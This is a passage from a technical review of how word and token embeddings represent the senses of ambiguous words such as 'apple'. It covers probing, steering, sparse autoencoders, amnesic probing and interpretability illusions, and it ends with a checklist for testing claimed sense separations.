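Watkins also moved in ten equal steps from one token's embedding to another's, for every pair in a set of ten words. The midpoint is an equal mixture of two unrelated words, much like the vector of an ambiguous word with two equally common senses. Between "radio" and "laundry", the definitions were about broadcasting for the first half, then became "a place where people go to buy or sell things", and then were about washing clothes. For most pairs, the definitions switched from one word to the other near the middle, sometimes with an unrelated definition in between. They rarely blended the two words, though one point between "Laos" and "trumpet" was defined as a trumpet-like instrument from the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia.

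The midpoint may contain both words even when the answer reflects only one. Each answer was generated by always taking the most likely next token, so a slightly weaker concept would leave no trace in it. A single definition of an ambiguous token will likewise tend to reveal only the dominant sense. Comparing the probabilities of two definitions would be a better test for a minor sense. The midpoints were also closer to the average than real tokens are, at a distance of about 0.75 instead of 1, which may account for some of the vague definitions.

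An image generator given a blend of two words can depict both. In *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022), White and Cotterell gave Stable Diffusion the average of two text encodings, such as those of "cat" and "tree". Of the resulting images, 41.5% contained both objects, 35.2% only the first, 20% only the second and 3.3% neither. These figures cover only pairs already seen to work, so they don't show how often blending produces both objects in general. "Cat" and "dog" produced a hybrid animal instead, perhaps because their encodings overlap too much to stay separate.

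White and Cotterell use this to explain why such generators sometimes draw both senses of "bat" for one prompt. When they edited an encoding towards one sense, that sense became more common in the images. These encodings are the output of a text encoder that has already processed the whole prompt, so they are evidence of how a later stage uses a mixture and only indirect evidence about the token embedding. Still, they show that a network can recover two concepts from one summed vector.

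### Vector arithmetic in part of the space

A well-known test of static embeddings is analogy arithmetic, in which Athens − Greece + China should give a vector close to Beijing. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tried this with vectors from inside the language model Llama-2-7b. They fed each word to the model after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and took the vector of the word's last token at a chosen layer. The raw vectors gave the right nearest neighbour only 47% of the time.

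Their explanation is that the vectors hold much besides meaning. The vector for "boat" may also encode that the word is lowercase, starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". A simple model shows how this could spoil the arithmetic. Suppose every word has a spelling part of length s, at right angles to its meaning and to the spelling parts of other words. Suppose also that a capital and its country differ in meaning by a vector of length m, which is the same for every country. The meaning of Athens − Greece + China is then exactly that of Beijing, but the spelling parts don't cancel. The squared distances from the result are

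to "Beijing": 4s²

to "China": m² + 2s²

"Beijing" is nearer only if s is less than about 0.71 m. If the embeddings carry more spelling information than that, the nearest word can be one already in the sum. Feucht and colleagues saw many such errors in some of their grammatical tasks.

To isolate the meaning, they used attention heads that copy text from earlier in a passage. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, a 2025 paper by some of the same researchers, distinguishes concept heads, which copy what a word means, from token heads, which copy its exact form. Each head has two weight matrices, V and O, that determine what it takes from a vector and what it passes on. The team summed O V over the 80 strongest concept heads and multiplied every word vector by the resulting matrix before doing the arithmetic.

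This raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. For capital cities, the arithmetic did as well as prompting the model with five examples. Using all of the attention heads worked less well for most tasks, so the gain came from selecting the right ones. The matrix worked just as well when the team kept only the strongest 256 of its 4,096 directions. Token heads helped instead with changes in word form. For analogies such as "code" to "coding" and "dance" to "dancing", Feucht and colleagues report about 80% accuracy with the token heads and 30% with raw vectors.

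The program looked for the nearest neighbour only among the words in each task, and the scores would be lower without that restriction. But the method has an advantage over fitting a direction to labelled examples, because the matrix comes from the model's own weights and the team could not have fitted it to the analogies by accident.

Accuracy on currencies was much lower without the introductory phrase, which the team suggests may be because names like "real" aren't recognisable as currencies out of context. The phrase settles the word's sense before the arithmetic begins, which isn't possible with a token embedding alone. A natural next step would be to look for the senses of "Apple" in the concept part of the space, where spelling interferes less.

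### Backpack models: several fixed vectors per word

A model can also have separate vectors built in. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, trained a model with 170 million parameters that gives every token 16 fixed vectors, which they call sense vectors. A network reads the text and decides only how much weight each vector gets. The model predicts the next token from the weighted sum

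o = Σ_j Σ_l α_jl C(x_j)_l

where C(x_j)_l is vector number l of word x_j and the weights α_jl are never negative. This resembles Arora and colleagues' formula for an ambiguous word, except that the weights change with the sentence and the sum covers all the words read so far.

The model predicted text much better with several vectors per word. In shorter training runs with a smaller version, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 38.6 with one vector per word to 29.3 with four and 26.0 with 16.

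However, Hewitt and colleagues say that the vectors don't align with traditional word senses. The vector with a given number tends to play a similar role across many words. Vector 3 predicts what comes next, such as "cutter" after "pizza" and "rate" after "interest". Vector 12 captures general relatedness, and for "Apple" it points to "iPhone". Vector 7 captures associations of names, and for "Apple" it points to "macOS", "iCloud" and "Siri". So the company sense of "Apple" is spread over at least two vectors. Training rewards whatever split helps to predict the next token. A model can apply the same 16 roles to every word, whereas each ambiguous word has its own list of senses.

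The vectors are still useful for editing. The team removed the "Apple" component from each of the vectors for "MacBook" and added a proportional amount of "HP". The model then continued a sentence about the MacBook with facts about HP's computers. The team showed only a few samples and did not measure how often the edit worked.

"Backpack Language Models" measured the effect of an edit on gender bias. For sentences about people in jobs such as nurse or CEO, it divided the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" by the smaller, so an unbiased model would score 1. Removing vector 10 of the job word, which carried much of the stereotype, lowered the Backpack's average score from 4.34 to 2.88. In an ordinary language model, projecting the difference between "he" and "she" out of the job word's token embedding lowered the average only from 7.02 to 6.72.

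That small change suggests that a property can be removed from a token embedding along one direction and still affect the model's output, perhaps because later layers identify the word from the rest of its vector and restore the association. Removing the company sense from the token "Apple" might fail for the same reason, even if the nearest neighbours of the edited vector were all fruit.

### Sparse autoencoders on ambiguous words

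Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for separate parts, called features, in a model that is already trained, which is the opposite of the Backpack approach. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these features distinguish a word's senses.

Their test, PS-Eval, has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, as "space" does in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half, it has different meanings, as when one sentence is about astronauts. By default, the team applied the autoencoder to the vectors in layer 4 of GPT-2 small and found the most active feature for the word in each sentence. The feature should be the same when the meaning is the same and different when it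 isn't.

The main scores are F1 for detecting pairs with the same meaning, and specificity, the share of pairs with different meanings whose top features also differ. Autoencoders with ReLU, the simplest activation function tested, had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. JumpReLU and TopK were designed to reconstruct the vectors more accurately with fewer active features, so autoencoders that did better on these usual measures did not separate meanings better. Autoencoders with more features generally did better, up to a point.

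F1 is only meaningful here when compared with a baseline. If the top feature only identified the word "space", it would be the same in every pair, giving a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67 without distinguishing any senses. An autoencoder applied to the token embeddings would get exactly this score, because the word's input vector is identical in both sentences. Its specificity would be 0, which would reveal the failure.

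Specificity rose in deeper layers and was higher for the output of attention than for the other parts of a layer. This fits the evidence that attention brings in the context that determines a word's sense. But specificity would also rise if deeper vectors varied more between sentences regardless of meaning, so a gain counts as better separation only if recall does not fall. PS-Eval also considers only the most active feature, so an autoencoder whose top feature identifies the word and whose second identifies its sense will fail the test even though it has separated the senses.

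## Judging what a separation shows about what the model learned

Suppose someone removes the company direction from "apple" and finds that the nearest neighbours of the result are all fruit. The claim that the model has learned both senses could then mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The vector holds information about both senses | A simple probe detects them in words it was not trained on | Whether any prediction depends on the information |
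| The model uses the information | Removing it changes the relevant predictions, and removing random directions does not | Whether the model keeps the senses apart |
| The model represents two distinct meanings | The model treats them as alternatives, choosing one to suit the context and making matching errors when it chooses wrongly | How it does so |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for a language model that refuses some requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, refusal is readable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result is enough to identify the model's refusal mechanism.

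Philosophers disagree about what the third claim requires. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a system represents something only if it holds the information, uses it for a task and can get it wrong. The paper rejects the last condition, but that condition is helpful for word senses. A language model can treat "bank" as a riverside in a sentence about loans and continue the text accordingly. A static table can't make that mistake, because it returns the same vector for "bank" every time.

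### Testing use in skip-gram

Skip-gram training adjusts vectors to make each word's observed contexts probable (Goldberg and Levy, 2014, *word2vec Explained*). A word vector w affects these probabilities only through its dot products with the context vectors. Moving w by a step t along a direction d changes its score with a context vector c by t (d · c). If d · c is zero for every context vector, the move changes no prediction. If it is the same for all of them, every context becomes more or less likely together and their order stays the same. A direction therefore affects how the model ranks contexts only to the extent that the context vectors vary along it.

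This suggests a better test than listing neighbours, which is to compare the predicted probabilities of context words before and after the shift, using words from sentences labelled as being about the fruit or the company. In the toy example, "apple" is (0.72, 0.56), and removing the company direction leaves (0.192, −0.144). The table adds invented context vectors for three words, one of which, "new", suits both senses equally.

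| Context word | Context vector | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| pie | (3, −3) | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| software | (−1, 4) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| new | (1, 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.53 |

"Software" falls sharply and "pie" rises, as they should. "New" also falls, because the removal took away what the company sense contributed to contexts that both senses share.

The test needs the context vectors, which most people delete after training. Mimno and Thompson, in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that skip-gram's word vectors lie in a narrow cone and its context vectors point roughly the opposite way. GloVe vectors did not show this pattern. In skip-gram, removing the direction of almost any word therefore tends to raise the scores of most contexts at once, whatever the word means, so the test has to compare changes between groups of contexts.

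Predicted contexts have another advantage over cosines. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues, 2025) points out that multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A, and every context vector by the transpose of A's inverse, leaves the dot products between word and context vectors unchanged. The predictions therefore stay the same, but the angles between word vectors can change.

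For example, the matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) keeps fruit at (1, 0) and moves company from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1) and "apple" to (0.3, 0.7). The weights of the two senses are still 0.3 and 0.7, but the cosine between "apple" and fruit drops from 0.79 to 0.39. Removing company by orthogonal projection now leaves (0.3, 0), which is pure fruit, whereas in the original table the result had a cosine of only 0.80 with fruit.

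*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) describes the same problem for tests that score embeddings by cosine. The problem may be milder in practice. If training penalises the length of the vectors, the only transformations that leave the objective unchanged are rotations, which preserve cosines. Ordinary training also probably favours some of the equivalent tables, since it starts from small vectors and changes them gradually. But the skip-gram objective itself doesn't determine the cosine between "apple" and fruit.

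Passing the context test would support the claim that skip-gram uses the information, but not that it has learned two distinct meanings, because it scores each context word separately without needing to select a sense. When "pie" appears near "apple", skip-gram can't make "software" less likely. A word with one broad meaning that occurred in the same contexts equally often would get the same vector. The vectors of other words may show that the contexts fall into two groups, but skip-gram's predictions for "apple" never depend on that grouping.

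### Random directions and irrelevant ones

A researcher who chooses "fruit" and "company" as the senses to separate has already supplied the distinction. Any two lists of words define a direction, and "apple" will have some position along it, so that position alone doesn't show that the model learned the distinction. The usual remedy is to repeat the experiment with random directions and compare the results.

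Random control vectors need as much tuning as the real vector they are compared with. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) added a vector for each language to a model's activations to improve its answers in that language. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the real vectors beat random ones by only 0.19 to 1.29 points. The paper attributes this small gap to the search for the best layer, position and step size, which partly adapted even the random vectors to the task. The gap was larger on mathematics problems, where the real vectors scored 65.87 and the random ones 62.43.

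Random baselines also changed the interpretation of a claim about language models. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* reported that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and that categories such as mammals, birds and fish form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions). Critics reran the code on emotions and on five categories of random words and got much the same results. The vectors for joy and sadness were nearly at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

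The orthogonality probably arises because random directions in the model's 2,048-dimensional space are already nearly orthogonal, and because the method first transforms the vectors to even out their variation, which pushes them further towards right angles. The simplices are even less surprising, since any three points not on a line form a triangle.

One of the paper's authors replied with better baselines. Shuffling the vectors among the words still produced right angles, but only because every word in the smaller category also belonged to the larger one. When the team estimated the two categories from separate words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. The random baselines undermined the pictures as evidence, but the more careful baseline recovered part of the original result.

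A random direction is often too weak a baseline, because it has little to do with any word. A direction for a real but irrelevant distinction, such as countries versus colours, is a stricter one. If removing that direction from "apple" also leaves a list of fruit as its nearest neighbours, the company direction had no special role.

### Why three-dimensional intuition misleads

On a globe, two random points can easily be 40° or 140° apart. In 1,000 dimensions, the angle between two random vectors is almost always within a few degrees of 90°, with a standard deviation of about 1.8°. Karlgren and Kanerva (2021), in *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space*, note that even an angle of 80° is rare enough there to be interesting. Its cosine is only 0.17, which would seem negligible to someone used to three dimensions.

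Two unrelated words can both be notably close to a third, as "gin" and "silicate" can be to "glass". According to Karlgren and Kanerva, adding up the vectors for the names of the months gives a combination of those names, not a representation of what a month is. The average of ten company names' vectors may likewise represent the company sense of "apple" poorly.

The 80° rule assumes that vectors spread evenly in all directions, but real ones often don't. Skip-gram vectors lie in a narrow cone, and GPT-J's token embeddings share a large average vector, so unrelated words have positive cosines in both. The right baseline for a cosine is therefore the cosines of unrelated words in the same embedding table.

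Toy examples in two dimensions, such as the one for "apple", have a related weakness. Removing one direction leaves only one other, so the result must point along that direction or opposite to it. In 300 dimensions, 299 directions remain, and most are unrelated to either sense.

### When no single direction turns up

In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish antonym pairs from synonym pairs using the difference between the two words' vectors. When no word appeared in both training and test pairs, logistic regression scored 0.49 with word2vec and 0.50 with GloVe, no better than chance. It therefore found no general direction for oppositeness, though one might expect such a direction because antonyms are supposed to differ in only one property. A small neural network scored 0.65 and 0.64, so the vectors did hold some relevant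 information.

The near-chance result is weaker evidence against a single direction than it appears. "Big" minus "small" and "small" minus "big" point in opposite directions but have the same label. If the pairs are in no fixed order, a linear classifier would fail even if every pair of antonyms lay along the same line. Earlier work that Luisto cites is better evidence against a single direction. It suggests that antonyms differ on a few dimensions, which vary from pair to pair. For example, "hot" and "cold" differ in temperature, and "big" and "small" in size.

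There may be no direction for ambiguity in general, even if one direction separates the senses of "apple" and another separates the senses of "suit". Failing to find a shared direction therefore doesn't show that the senses are missing from the vectors.

Luisto also paired the same words at random to check whether classifiers were responding to the word lists instead of the relation. The network's word2vec score was 0.81 when the same words could appear in both training and test pairs and 0.65 when they could not, which suggests some memorising.

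### Probes that learn the task themselves

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this kind of memorising directly. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising individual words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

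They probed ELMo, an early contextual model, for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, giving a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The network's extra 0.1 points on the real task could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to limit memorisation in such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

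Control tasks don't transfer directly to static embeddings. In ELMo, the same word occurs many times with different vectors, so a probe can memorise the word's random label in training and use it when the word appears again in the test. A static table has only one vector per word. If the test words are all new, as in WIKI-PSE, no probe can predict their random labels, and the control score will be near chance for weak and strong probes alike. Testing on new words rules out memorising but not shortcuts such as recognising people's full names, which need separate controls.

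The method has critics even where it applies. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, although other tests suggested that it could learn little by itself. The paper concludes that the model's representations can help a probe fit random labels, so a high control score doesn't always mean that the probe can learn much by itself.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) rejects the usual preference for simple probes, on the grounds that probing should estimate how much information the vectors contain. By that standard, the first of the three claims is almost trivial for a static table. As long as every word has a different vector, even a random one, the vector identifies the word, and a large enough lookup table could then supply all its senses. The important measure is how easily a probe can find the senses of words that weren't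 in its training data.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring this by the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone who already has the vectors. That length includes the effort of learning the probe. Control tasks have still remained standard, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy.

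### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can be accurate and selective and still find information that the model doesn't use to make its predictions. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests for use by removing the information and seeing how the model's predictions change. The removal step, a method from Ravfogel and colleagues, is repeated until no new linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. The model then makes its predictions from what is left.

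They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which predicted the correct word about 94% of the time when the input included that word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
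| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe identified where phrases start with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common label, yet removing this information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information clearly did harm. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing any 738 dimensions destroys nearly everything.

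Removal can also take away other properties correlated with the target. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final stage. This restored the original accuracy for most properties but only part of it for grammatical relations. Full recovery suggests that losing the labeled information caused the drop in accuracy.

Removing a single direction is a much less reliable test. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed a probe's direction from small sequence models and then trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was as accurate as the old one in every case checked. Jiang explains this with the example of a vector that stores the same value twice, (y, y). If the probe reads the first number, removing its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second. Whether the model's performance suffers depends only on which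 copy it was using.

When Jiang removed directions until no linear probe worked, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by less than 3%. Removing single directions had made the same representations look unimportant. The "barde" example shows a similar gap for static vectors, since words from the kitchen sense stayed on the list after the bacon direction was removed.

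In Jiang's example, which directions are removed matters as much as how many. The average vectors for the two values of y differ along (1, 1), and once that direction is removed, a probe can no longer read y. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) uses this approach instead of repeated removal. Mean projection deletes the differences between the class averages, and LEACE stops any linear probe from reading the property while changing the vectors as little as possible. Both should destroy less unrelated information than removing hundreds of directions.

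### The best direction for reading may be a poor one for steering

The direction that best detects a property may not be the best direction for changing it. Suppose the first coordinate of a word's vector is the sum of how company-like the word is and how formal its contexts are, and the second coordinate is formality alone. The best probe for company-likeness subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But company words differ from other words only in the first coordinate. Moving a word's vector along (1, −1) would make the word more company-like but less formal.

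Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

d ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average vectors of the two classes, and Σ measures how the vectors vary within a class. A small λ gives a direction that corrects for this variation and is suited to detection, while a very large λ gives the plain difference between the averages. To compare directions fairly, they chose the step sizes so that a step in any direction changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

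In three language models, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the plain difference than the best probe was. A sweep over layers gave the expected order in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, but the exact optimum was less stable. An intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the plain difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

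If moving along a probe's direction doesn't change a model's behaviour, that is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the property. The probe may also be poor. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) intervened on three directions meant to capture when a model gives way and flips its answer. Intervening on the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing, while intervening on the one with 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. The weakest probe had still passed a test of statistical significance, so a direction from a statistically significant probe may have no visible effect on behaviour.

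Interventions along different directions can have the same effect. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained steering vectors to make a model treat a code name as a real thing, such as "City 12345" as London. Vectors from different random starts had low cosine similarity with each other and with the obvious choice, the vector for London minus the vector for the code name. Similarly, finding a direction that makes a model treat "apple" as a fruit wouldn't show that the model itself uses that direction to represent the fruit sense.

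### Interventions through a dormant pathway

An intervention can even produce the expected change through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output normally comes entirely from the third.

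For x = 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1). Replacing their component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the one from x = 5 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes as if the input had changed, although the third unit, which normally carries the input, is still 1. The intervention used the difference in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second.

The team found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In the test sentences, two people such as Mary and John go to a shop, John hands something over, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. Patching one direction in a middle layer removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but patching that whole part of the layer removed none of it. When the team left out the portion of the direction that doesn't affect the output of the next weights, the effect dropped to 13.5%. Under the same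 check, the effect of a direction elsewhere in the model, for which the team had independent evidence, fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They regard it as an ordinary fact about how networks spread information over many units. They also note the GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything.

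Their main argument is that the check also rejects the third unit in the toy network, which does carry the input. Removing the ignored portion of its direction reduces the effect to 20%, but only because the remaining portion is used at its shortened length. Rescaled to length 1, that portion has the full effect, but so does the remainder of the misleading direction. The toy network outputs a single number, which makes it too simple for the check to distinguish the two directions, so it provides little evidence about larger models.

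No input can produce the pattern (3, 2, 1), because the second unit is always zero, and this is a more direct warning sign. An edited word vector can be unusual in the same way. Its effect on predicted contexts is better evidence of what the model learned if its length and its distance to its neighbours are still similar to those of real word vectors.

### Checks for a claimed separation

1. Before looking at any results, choose the list of senses, the seed words and the step size, and decide which of the three claims the experiment is meant to support.
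2. Use different words to choose the direction and to test it.
3. Repeat the procedure with shuffled labels, random directions and a real but irrelevant distinction, tuning each as carefully as the original.
4. Apply the same edit to words that lack the sense. If "microsoft" also turns into a fruit, the edit put the fruit there.
5. Report how much of the vector is left, and compare its cosines with those of unrelated words in the same table.
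6. After removing a sense from all the vectors, train a new probe to see whether the information has gone.
7. Measure predictions as well as neighbours. In skip-gram these are the probabilities of labelled context words, and in a language model they are its outputs.
8. Before claiming two distinct meanings, show that the model chooses between them in context.
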